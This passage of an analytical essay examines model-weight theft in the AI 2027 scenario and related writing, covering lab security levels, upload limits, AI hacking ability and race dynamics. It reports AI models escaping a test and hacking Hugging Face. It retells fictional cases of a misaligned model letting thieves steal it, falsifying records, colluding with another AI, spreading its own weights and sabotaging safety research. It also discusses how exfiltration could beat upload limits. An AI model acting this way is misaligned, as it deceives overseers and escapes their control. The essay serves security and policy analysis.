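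One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had regarded a second theft as a toss-up and left it out for two main reasons. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much slower, and DeepCent was only two or three months behind, so it had little to gain from an operation that took months. Both reasons assume that the limit holds. If compression cuts the transfer to three weeks, or to six days, China would receive a model still well ahead of its own, and a second attempt would look much more attractive. The team's choice is easier to defend for Agent-3 before July, while OpenBrain keeps it in-house, than for a model that millions of people use.

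### What the companies' security looks like in late 2026

Upload limits are now in use. In May 2025, a month after AI 2027 came out, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave a protected system. ASL-3 is the company's standard for models that could help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic argued that the large size of the weights helps the defender, since unusual traffic can trigger an automatic block. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would struggle to finish before being noticed.

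By February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* listed the limits first among ten notable controls. Employees also needed a second employee's approval to access the weights, and staff devices could run only approved software. The report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", which fits both the 3 terabytes in the story and the 8 in the forecast. It doesn't give figures for the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

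Anthropic did not design these measures to stop a theft like the one in AI 2027. In the same report, it says its ASL-3 protections are meant for criminals, activists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It excluded states using newly discovered flaws and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Stopping these attackers, it wrote, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In AI 2027, a state steals Agent-2 with the help of such an insider.

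Less is public about OpenAI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on how companies protect the models they use internally, found some evidence that OpenAI was taking similar steps. It put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It noted that Anthropic's limits work at the network level, while SL4 requires limits built into the hardware, which are harder for an intruder to switch off.

The latest outside assessment is slightly worse. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found both companies highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed them at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes the same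 article as putting both below level 3.

Dean had forecast 3.3 for this month, which was close but perhaps a little optimistic. The reviewers used RAND's scale, and Dean's version is stricter because it requires a 95 percent chance of success. A company just below RAND's level 3 would probably be at level 2 by Dean's rules. This makes little difference to how plausible a theft is, since neither level is meant to stop a state.

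A lapse in 2026 also showed how people can get around good technical defenses. In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside firms had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They had access to that model for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights. The company could cut the contractors off because the model ran on its own servers, but it couldn't have stopped someone who had copied the weights from using them.

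The companies are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* announced a working prototype that checks whether replies come from a given set of weights. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, proposed this kind of defense. The prototype runs on the systems that serve the company's models. While building it, Anthropic began adding digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, and these have so far caught one harmless fault.

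Isolated networks, which RAND considers necessary for SL5, have been harder. In May, Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October it had tested what its main work would look like under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a long list of further security improvements by July 1, 2027. But it thinks its models could automate the work of large teams of top researchers as early as the beginning of 2027. If both dates are right, the company would have a model at least as valuable as Agent-2 for several months before it completes most of those improvements.

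Level 5 looks unattainable by December 2027 unless a government intervenes on the scale that AI 2027 describes. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drew up the first detailed requirements for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and aim for 2028 or 2029. They started with buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan these years ahead, whereas a company can tighten its software within a few weeks of a theft.

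### AI hackers

Dean also forecast how good AI would be at hacking. One measure is Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. Dean expected OpenBrain's best internal model to solve 80 percent of them by December 2025 and all by December 2026, given ten attempts at each and a budget no larger than the cost of paying a human.

The other measure is the hacking horizon. A model with a horizon of five hours succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that take five top professionals five hours. Dean derived the horizon from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems. The fastest human team needed 25 hours for the hardest one, but competition problems are meant to be solvable. Dean assumed that a team attacking a real target might have to try about five approaches before one worked. A model that could solve every Cybench problem would therefore have a horizon of about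 25 ÷ 5 = 5 hours, which is the forecast for December 2026.

The five-hour figure is hard to test because that would require timing teams of expensive professionals on many realistic tasks. The rate of growth is easier to compare. In the forecast, the horizon rises sixfold during 2026, from 50 minutes to five hours, or a doubling about every four and a half months. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the British government's estimate that AI abilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight previously, which amounts to at least eightfold growth in a year. The tasks differ, but progress seems to have been at least as fast as Dean expected.

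Results outside competitions support this. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and have a working attack by morning, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. In most of the operations that Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had taken. These cases show that attackers already use AI throughout a break-in, including to remove data. Anthropic chose which cases to include, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

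A state with such models needs fewer expert hackers for each attempt, so it can try more often and against more companies. But the models don't make a connection any faster. A thief who reaches the weights with an AI's help still has to get several terabytes past the upload limit, unless the AI can also find a way to switch the limit off. As models improve, it therefore matters more whether the limit is set in software or in hardware.

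A model could also steal its own weights. Dean polled ten specialists, who estimated on average that a model would need a hacking horizon of roughly a year, or about 3,000 hours, to copy itself out of an SL4 datacenter. Dean put the chance that OpenBrain's best model could do so at under 1 percent in December 2026 and 30 percent a year later. Real models are probably far below that horizon, but companies have had trouble containing them in places less secure than an SL4 datacenter. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous attacker had hacked its systems. A few days later, OpenAI revealed that the attacker was its own models, which had escaped from an internal test (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

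## How much of AI 2027's race depends on the theft

AI 2027 doesn't show how the race would have gone without the theft of Agent-2, but it gives enough figures for a rough estimate. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and Dean expected the lag to remain that long until China stole the weights in early 2027. In August 2027, six months after the theft, DeepCent is two months behind.

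### The race without the theft

The following estimate uses the scenario's numbers but does not appear in it. OpenBrain's research multiplier is 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August. DeepCent is two months behind in August, and its multiplier is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June. If the lag had stayed at six months, DeepCent would be where OpenBrain was in February, with a multiplier of about 3. In August it would do about three months' worth of research instead of ten, while OpenBrain did 25.

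Even six months is probably too short an estimate of the lag. The lag would stay constant only if DeepCent sped up exactly as OpenBrain had half a year earlier, with half the computing power, and it can't do that even with a stolen model. After the theft, the lag grows by roughly a month every three months, from almost nothing to two months in August and, in the race ending of AI 2027, three months in November. If a six-month lag had grown at that rate from February, DeepCent would have been eight months behind in August, with a multiplier of about 2.

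| Version | DeepCent's lag in August 2027 | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the theft | 2 months | 10 | 25 |
| No theft, constant lag | 6 months | about 3 | 25 |
| No theft, growing lag | 8 months | about 2 | 25 |

By October, when the Oversight Committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, the lag would have grown to nearly nine months. DeepCent would have just built a model about as good as Agent-2, eight months after China steals Agent-2 in the story.

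A longer lag would also let OpenBrain pause for longer before DeepCent caught up. At half of OpenBrain's speed, DeepCent needs about four months to make up a two-month lag. It would need a year to make up a six-month lag, or longer if the lag had grown.

### Secrets, chips and American rivals

Stolen algorithmic secrets, which by August include the plans for Agent-4, would have kept DeepCent closer to OpenBrain than these figures suggest. Dean expected about 2,000 OpenBrain employees to have access to important secrets in 2026, and up to 1 percent of them, or about 20 people, to be leaking those secrets. He started from a rate of 0.5 percent, roughly the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff.

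Without the theft, some of those 20 might have kept access longer. In Dean's account, the number of employees with access falls to about 200 in 2027, partly because automated research needs fewer people and partly because the theft prompts the government to get involved.

The weights would also have been less safe if China had made no attempt to steal them in February. OpenBrain might still have had its fast connections open in March, when it had Agent-3, and China might have stolen a better model a month or two later. For the lag to reach eight or nine months, OpenBrain would have had to keep its weights safe until October, with less help from the government and less reason to hurry.

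Without the theft, however, DeepCent's lag might have grown faster than in the estimate, because it is short of chips and would have used them less well without the stolen Agent-2 to help its engineers. In August 2027, China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, almost all of it used by DeepCent. OpenBrain alone has 20 percent, and all American companies together have 70 percent.

*Review: AI 2027*, published in the magazine *Inference*, treats chips as even more important. It argues that AI companies already have more ideas than they can test. A change that helps a small model can hurt a large one, so a company may have to try it at ten or twelve model sizes before trusting it. Automated coders can write the experiments faster, but the company still needs chips to run them. The reviewer expects a superhuman coder to make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast. In the scenario,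 Agent-3 makes it 4 times as fast in March and 10 times as fast by June.

The *Inference* review quotes the researcher Sholto Douglas, who guessed that Google's Gemini project would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the computing power. If the same relationship holds for smaller differences, a company with half the chips and the same model would go about 60 percent as fast:

0.5^(log₁₀ 5) ≈ 0.5^0.7 ≈ 0.62

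On that estimate, a thief with half of OpenBrain's chips would start falling behind again as soon as it had the stolen model running.

Smaller multipliers would also make any lag less important. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 in August and about 50 in September, so in those two months it makes about as much progress as unaided human researchers would make in 75 months. A rival two months behind in October is therefore more than six years of unaided research behind. With a multiplier of 3, a two-month lag would equal six months of unaided research, and a six-month lag would equal eighteen months. The theft would still help China, but it would matter much less to the race.

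The reviewer also argues that the arms race depends on two assumptions: that small early differences between the countries' models grow into huge ones, and that the country with the better AI can then overpower all the others. The reviewer is unsure of both, but accepts that governments might start a race merely because they believed them.

OpenBrain also has American competitors, which AI 2027 puts three to nine months behind. In July they release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January. Without the theft, DeepCent would probably be no closer to OpenBrain than these companies are, and the nearest of them might be well ahead of DeepCent. If OpenBrain paused alone for six months, it could lose its lead to an American rival. But the US government has legal power over American companies, and the White House already has plans to take over their datacenters if needed. The government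 could order all of them to stop, but it would need a treaty or an attack to stop DeepCent.

### Would the committee still vote to continue?

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. One of the main arguments it hears against a pause is that DeepCent is close behind. If DeepCent had been six or nine months behind, OpenBrain could have gone back to Agent-3, spent several months building a safer successor and still been ahead of China. That could plausibly have persuaded two members to change sides, which would have reversed the result.

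Other arguments for continuing are unrelated to China. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, and the CEO offers an apparent compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. After the vote, OpenBrain's leaders are easily convinced that a few quick fixes have solved the problem. They might have been convinced just as easily if OpenBrain had had a longer lead.

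In October, the case for continuing in AI 2027 is that OpenBrain's lead is too small to risk. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and the growing lead becomes a reason to continue. China's General Secretary fears that the United States could use its AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that the models may be misaligned, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. People who accept both arguments would probably have kept going with a six-month lead as well.

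The *Inference* review finds this part of the story extremely unrealistic. It argues that great powers want a stable balance, and that leaders on both sides would be frightened by anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence. They would want to check each other's capabilities and have their own checked. If so, a long American lead would worry Washington as well as Beijing, and a deal might be more likely without the theft.

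Commercial rivalry could have led OpenBrain to the same choice. From the start, it automates its research to beat its American competitors as well as China. When those competitors catch up a little in July and ask for regulations to slow it down, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini. A company in that position would be reluctant to switch off its best AI researcher even if China had no AI program.

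Officials might also fear China even if they lacked good evidence of how close it was. Washington knows from the theft that DeepCent has Agent-2. Without it, intelligence agencies would have to estimate the progress of a project that China has cut off from outside networks, and cautious officials might assume the worst. Even an accurate estimate might not reassure them. In August, American defense officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenseless against cyberattacks. Without the theft, the United States would have about that lead, and some of those officials would surely want to press on and use it.

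A misaligned AI could also encourage the race. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November, and Agent-5 keeps the committee from seeing evidence that would make it stop. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. By then it would hardly matter how far behind DeepCent was. But this doesn't explain the October vote. Agent-4 has sabotaged some safety research by October and runs much of OpenBrain's daily work, but the scenario doesn't show it lobbying the committee.

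The theft seems to affect what a slowdown could achieve more than whether the committee chooses one. Even with a nine-month lead, the vote might have gone either way. But if the committee had voted to stop, the safety researchers could have had most of a year instead of a few months. Leaving out the theft might have let the scenario's team write the longer slowdown that they couldn't otherwise make realistic.

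### One theft or two

The team could also have written in a second theft, which they considered about as likely as not and a commenter on a draft thought likely. OpenBrain has only three main models before December 2027, when its security becomes good enough to stop a state, so two thefts would mean losing two-thirds of them. But AI progress in the scenario is so fast that China has time for only a few operations lasting a month or more.

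A second theft would have changed the October debate over a pause. If China had copied Agent-4 in September, DeepCent would have had a model as good as OpenBrain's and lacked only the chips, which would have strengthened the argument against pausing. But the safety researchers could have replied that the Chinese copy was just as dangerous. If Agent-4 was working against OpenBrain, it might also work against DeepCent, and switching it off in the United States would have left the copy at Tianwan running. The two governments would therefore have had much more reason to agree on a pause.

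DeepCent's lag in October could be nearly nine months if China steals no models, two months if it steals one, or almost nothing if it steals two. AI 2027 includes one theft, which puts the lag toward the short end of that range.

One of the scenario's authors was also unsure about sabotage. The team assumed that American and Chinese attacks on each other's projects would roughly cancel out. If attacking were easier than defending, both projects might slow down a lot, and a lead of a few months would be worth less to either side.

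### The gap in late 2026

China is not publicly known to have stolen a leading American model's weights, but Chinese models are not far behind. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies, for each major open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of AI ability. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models.

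The size of the gap depends on the date it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day every day. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at its release in the summer.

Other measures give different gaps. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be a better guide. At the other extreme, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on another index on the day it launched, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which had scored 58.

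These comparisons all use public models, whereas DeepCent's six-month lag before the theft is measured against OpenBrain's best internal models. A footnote in AI 2027 uses DeepSeek's R1 to illustrate the difference. R1, a Chinese model, came out in January 2025, a month after OpenAI's comparable o1. The team thought the real gap was wider, because OpenAI probably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before it released o1. Even the public gap is hard to measure, since Raschka puts R1 130 days behind rather than a month.

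If American companies still keep their best models to themselves for about three months, a public gap of three months means a real gap of about six, which would match DeepCent's lag in the scenario before the theft. Chinese companies also finish their models some time before releasing them, so the real gap may be a little smaller. Either way, the public scores don't show that a Chinese company could get within two months of OpenBrain's secret models without stealing one.

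Because of secrecy, public scores could even show the wrong country in the lead. In the spring of 2027, OpenBrain's best public models still belong to the Agent-1 family. If DeepCent had released the stolen Agent-2 then, Raschka's method would have put China ahead, although OpenBrain already had Agent-3.

Still, the small public gap makes part of the plot easier to believe without a theft. Officials who want to keep racing could point to published scores and say that China is two or three months behind. China could also stay that close without taking any weights, through means such as hiring, published research, stolen secrets and distillation, so a small gap is weak evidence that it has secretly stolen a model.

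It is less clear that Chinese companies could stay close once AI did most of the research. If they fell behind at the rate DeepCent does after the theft, a three-month lag in December 2026 would grow to six months by September 2027. The real chip shortage may also be worse than the one in the story. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The estimate leaves out imported and smuggled chips, but AI 2027 forecast that Huawei would supply more than half of China's new AI computing power in the year to mid-2026.

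Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Money may matter as much as chips in the long run. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that the future of open models will depend more on economics than on ability, since companies need revenue from AI to pay for further investment.

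The small gap may also weaken China's motive for theft. AI 2027 leaves out a second theft partly because DeepCent, two or three months behind, had little to gain from it. Real Chinese companies are already about that close on public scores, so the same reasoning would count against even a first theft if it took months. It applies much less to a secret model such as Agent-2, because the thief also gains the months between the model's completion and its release.

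## Theft in other scenarios and strategy essays

Ten months before AI 2027 came out, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that China might steal a leading model just as AI began to automate AI research. He was arguing for better security and did not give a date for the theft. Other writers treat spying as a permanent part of rivalry. In a later story from the AI Futures Project, a model helps the people trying to steal it. The same group recommends publishing most of the algorithmic secrets and guarding the weights.

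### Locking down the labs

Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence would decide military competition between the great powers. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he complained that AI companies measured their security against ordinary startups instead of national defense projects. He thought they could barely keep out amateurs, let alone North Korea or China's Ministry of State Security. Dean's level 2 rating for OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2024 suggests Aschenbrenner underestimated their defenses against amateurs, but by either account the companies were far from able to stop a state.

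Aschenbrenner thought the worst time for a weight theft would be when a model could do the work of AI researchers. Even if China were well behind, it could run copies of the stolen model to automate its own research and wipe out the American lead. The United States would then have no time to spare for safety. AI 2027 follows almost the same logic, except that DeepCent has half as many chips as OpenBrain and soon starts falling behind again. Aschenbrenner was less reassured by China's chip shortage, because he thought China might build power plants and datacenters faster than the United States.

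He considered algorithmic secrets more urgent. One could argue that nobody would care if China stole GPT-4, so the companies had years to prepare. He replied that they were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI, and that these could leak at any time. He thought the secrets might be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, a project would need this much of a head start to gain the same advantage:

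tenfold: 8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 27 months

hundredfold: 8 × log₂ 100 ≈ 53 months

Chinese models are now three to ten months behind on most public comparisons, much less than either figure. Perhaps many of the methods leaked, as Aschenbrenner feared, but published research could also explain the small gap.

Aschenbrenner wanted to prevent leaks rather than respond to them. Companies would isolate their datacenters from outside networks and guard them as heavily as military bases. Researchers would be strictly vetted and work in secure rooms like those governments use for classified documents. These measures would slow research, perhaps by 10 percent, and a company that adopted them alone might lose to its American competitors. But if every company adopted them, the country would keep most of its speed and leak much less. He therefore wanted the government involved early, since good security takes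 years to build.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's managers overrule the security staff for the reason he described, and the government sends its own people only after China has the weights. The story shows how little a government can recover by tightening security after a theft, though it doesn't show that his plan would have worked.

### Spying as a permanent condition

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes no single theft either. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten every other state, because it could either use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded.

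Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because a large datacenter is fairly easy to damage.

The sabotage could escalate. Intelligence agencies would first find out what a rival was building. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, might then tamper with the weights or training data, while hackers secretly disrupted training. If that failed, a state could openly attack a datacenter's cooling system or power supply, or as a last resort bomb the building. Any leading power could do this to any other. In AI 2027, by contrast, the United States attacks DeepCent's computers only after China has stolen Agent-2.

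The spies in this account mainly want information. A government can't credibly threaten to stop a project it doesn't know about, so deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly what the other is doing. But an insider with enough access to alter the weights could often copy them too. A company that found an intruder might not know at first whether the aim was to watch, steal or destroy, and its government might have to respond before finding out.

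Aschenbrenner's lockdown could make this worse. If the United States completely isolated its best datacenters, China would find it harder to steal the weights, but also harder to monitor the project or quietly slow it down. Chinese leaders might then assume the worst and consider an open attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do want companies to protect their weights, and they criticize people who would keep releasing the weights of advanced models publicly. But their main concern there is keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Security at around SL3 or SL4 would do much to achieve that without shutting out the most capable states.

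The value of a theft also depends on whether sabotage is as easy as the strategy assumes. If it is, China gains less from stealing a model, because the United States can damage the datacenters that run it. In AI 2027, the American cyberattacks do little harm because China has already isolated DeepCent's main site, and stopping DeepCent would probably take missiles. A president might well decide that a two-month lead was not worth a war. The strategy seems more convincing for a project that is still training its first dangerous model than for one that has just stolen a finished one.

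### China steals Agent-2 again

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a comfortable lead over its American competitors. The lead is much smaller in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where two other fictional American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind, and China has spies in all three American companies.

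Having three close competitors should make a theft easier. A thief who can't get into OpenBrain can take a slightly older model from whichever company has the weakest security. Suppose that China has a 40 percent chance of success against each company and that the attempts are independent:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 percent

The true figure would be lower if the companies had the same defenses, because an attack that failed against one would probably fail against the others. The scenario doesn't cover this. China steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain between January and April, with little attempt to hide it. DeepCent trains the model further to release it as Deep-1.

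The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the security teams of all three companies and tightening their contracts. The story includes no retaliatory cyberattack on DeepCent. The companies accept the new rules but keep developing their models as fast as they can, because any company that slows down will lose to its American rivals.

In AI 2027, the strongest argument against a pause is that DeepCent is two months behind. In this scenario, China's theft still turns DeepCent from a distant follower into a serious competitor. But OpenBrain already has other competitors one month behind before the theft, so it would be reluctant to pause even if DeepCent didn't exist.

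When evidence emerges that Agent-4 is misaligned, the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down, although officials worry about losing to China. The shutdown, in the autumn, sets the United States back less than it would in AI 2027 because Elaris, a second American company, has a strong model of its own, Elara-3, which is somewhat less capable but looks more trustworthy. The presence of a second company also makes racing more intense earlier, in the spring.

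Besides making the race closer, the author changed how Agent-4 behaves when it faces a shutdown, made alignment slightly easier and made the government somewhat more competent. Any of these changes could explain why the President acts differently.

### The theft that Agent-4 allows

In September, Agent-4 plans an escape because it expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned. It could copy its own weights out, but then it would have few chips to run on, no excuse if caught and no powerful allies. China often tries to steal models, and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, so it lets the next attempt succeed.

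In early October, Chinese hackers get a full copy of Agent-4. They don't know that the model helped them, and OpenBrain doesn't notice the theft. Agent-4 later alters its records to hide what it did. DeepCent gives Deep-1 the stolen weights to study. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two models secretly agree to work together. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 improves so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

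American intelligence learns in November that DeepCent has a far better model than it had two months earlier, but not where the improvement came from. By then the President has ordered the shutdown, unaware that China had a copy. Because the theft is secret, the two governments have less reason to pause together than they would after an open theft of Agent-4. China is ahead for the first time, and the President responds by moving most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

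This second theft depends heavily on how OpenBrain limits its outgoing data. The hackers work much as they did when they stole Agent-2, but in AI 2027 OpenBrain has closed most of the fast connections that made the first theft possible. The later story doesn't mention an upload limit. Agent-4 might be able to switch off a limit set in software, but one built into the hardware could delay the hackers until OpenBrain had shut the model down.

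DeepCent also decides to freeze its copies of Agent-4, but the model first sends its weights to several small datacenters around the world. On November 5 it has them posted on public platforms and underground forums. The US government gets the major platforms to remove them, but too late. It threatens trade restrictions against any country that runs the model and offers to share 15 percent of American AI computing power with countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, start using Agent-4 anyway.

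From this point, the lag between the United States and China matters less than how many chips each country has. The United States has by far the most, and by December it has narrowly regained the lead with Elara-3. But it can't recall the copies of Agent-4, and the misaligned models have gained enough military influence to bargain for a treaty.

Kokotajlo commented that these events felt a bit too fast and the treaty a bit too optimistic. He also admitted that Agent-4 accepting its shutdown without resisting is a flaw in AI 2027's slowdown ending. The later scenario raises the possibility, missing from most discussions of state theft, that an AI guarding its own weights may have reasons to let a thief in.

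### Plan A: publish the algorithms, guard the weights

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, on July 9, 2026, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In Axios' *First look* (2026), lead author Thomas Larsen proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that they can verify without trusting each other. They account for nearly all AI chips and inspect each other's datacenters, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

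The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, says the best option is to make almost all AI research public, including the algorithms and code, while protecting the weights from theft, even by states. The planners think SL5 security for algorithmic secrets would be incredibly difficult, because researchers can memorize many of the ideas. To keep those secrets in, a government would have to stop the researchers from leaving the datacenter or communicating with anyone outside.

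The team gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements. If companies published nearly everything, about 67 percent would leak. The rest would include improvements that depend on very large datasets. If researchers worked inside a secure area but could go home, about 47 percent would leak. Confining them to the area would reduce this to 14 percent. The team says it has no security experts and would like experts to make their own estimates.

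Publication would leak about 20 percentage points more than letting researchers go home at night. But it would let outside scientists check whether the models were safe, and let courts and the public see how companies trained them. Companies would also have less reason to race for a new method if competitors could read about it immediately. The planners accept the extra leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. They would limit the damage by slowing the discovery of new algorithms.

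This is nearly the reverse of Aschenbrenner's advice, but he was writing for a world without a deal. In that world, if the United States published its best methods while China kept its methods secret, China would gain without giving anything up. The case for guarding the weights holds with or without a deal. The Plan A team thinks its deal is unlikely. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports that five of the authors put the chance of Plan A at between 3 and 15 percent. They consider an all-out race, which they call Plan D, the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50 percent.

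The main defense for the weights is an upload limit of about 1 megabyte per second at the research datacenters, slightly lower than OpenBrain's limit in AI 2027. Companies would bid for the right to use this connection, and a public database would keep a copy of everything that went through it. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that copying a model out over the network would take decades. The limit alone doesn't get that far for a 10-terabyte model:

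using the whole connection: 10 TB ÷ 1 MB per second ≈ 116 days

using 1 percent of it: 10 TB ÷ 10 KB per second ≈ 32 years

The longer estimate is reasonable if a thief has to hide the weights in a small part of the permitted traffic, or if models become much larger. Sixteenfold compression would reduce 32 years to two. The public record of outgoing data is therefore as important for security as the limit itself, because outsiders could use it to spot the hidden file.

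The weights also have to be sent to the datacenters that serve customers. These datacenters would accept any request but release only replies that the operators had verified as genuine outputs of an approved model. Rinberg and colleagues proposed a similar check. At the research datacenters, guards would search people for storage devices on their way in and out.

### What a secret project could do with stolen weights

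A country that cheated on the deal would still need chips. Alexander writes that inspectors could account for at least 98.5 percent of China's chips, which leaves 1.5 percent that China might hide. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that a tenfold cut in computing power might make research about three times slower. Combining this with AI 2027's figures, in which China has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and OpenBrain 20 percent, gives a rough idea of the secret project's speed:

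hidden computing power: 1.5% × 10% = 0.15 percent of the world total

compared with OpenBrain: 20 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 133 times less

slowdown: 3^(log₁₀ 133) ≈ 10 times

Work that would take OpenBrain a year would take the secret project about ten. Alexander says the team estimates somewhat more than a decade. Stolen weights would let the project skip part of the work, though they would not provide more chips. A copy of an average model might save little work. In the scenario, the two countries pause in 2035 with AI that matches top human experts, and a copy of that model would put the cheater close to superintelligence. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls a weight leak harmful but not necessarily fatal, and expects strong protection to become necessary at about that level.

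A theft would do more damage under some of the alternatives to Plan A. In Plan C, the leading American company slows down for safety but tries to stay ahead of China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the American lead was about six months, so the company could give up only a few months of it. If China stole the newest model, most of the lead would disappear and the company might go back to racing.

Hamamoto reports that Lifland gives Plan C a 40 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and an all-out race a 25 percent chance, though Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers. On those figures, a theft that turned Plan C into an all-out race would reduce the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Under Plan A, the two countries have agreed to go at the same pace, so a smaller lag would not put the same pressure on the Americans.

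### When something other than theft drives the story

*Plateau* is one of five scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which vary in how fast AI improves and how few organizations control the best systems. In *Plateau*, AI runs into technical limits. Developers have too little new data to train on, and AI agents learn to fool the automated checks that grade their work instead of getting better at it. AI ends up useful for narrow tasks, and nobody achieves AGI.

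A stolen model would be worth much less in this world. The thief would save the cost of training it, but the model would not speed up research much, so the leader could wait a few months for safety without risking the loss of a decisive advantage.

*Plateau* has proved to be a poor forecast. It has models still struggling with basic reasoning in 2026, when Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws and write working attacks overnight. It remains a useful contrast. The Centre for Future Generations knew of the theft plot, because it consulted other scenario projects, including AI 2027, while preparing its scenarios.

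China could also catch up without stealing weights. Anthropic has published two scenarios for competition with China in 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind. In these scenarios, the outcome depends mainly on whether the United States tightens its controls on advanced chips and disrupts Chinese companies' distillation of American models. Anthropic sells the models that those companies want to copy, so it has both a commercial and a security interest in disrupting distillation.

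Distillation is less dramatic than a two-hour theft, and it can continue for years. But companies can distill only models they can query, usually ones already on sale. Distillation would help DeepCent keep up with OpenBrain's public products but wouldn't give it Agent-2. If companies keep their best models internal for longer, distillation will become less useful and stealing the weights more attractive.

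The table compares how these texts treat theft and spying, with AI 2027 for reference.

| Text | Date | Thief | Target | Detection | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | February 2027 | China | Agent-2 | almost at once | tighter security, cyberattacks on DeepCent | DeepCent two months behind in August |
| Situational Awareness | secrets already, weights later | China | both | not the focus | lock down the companies in advance | American lead disappears |
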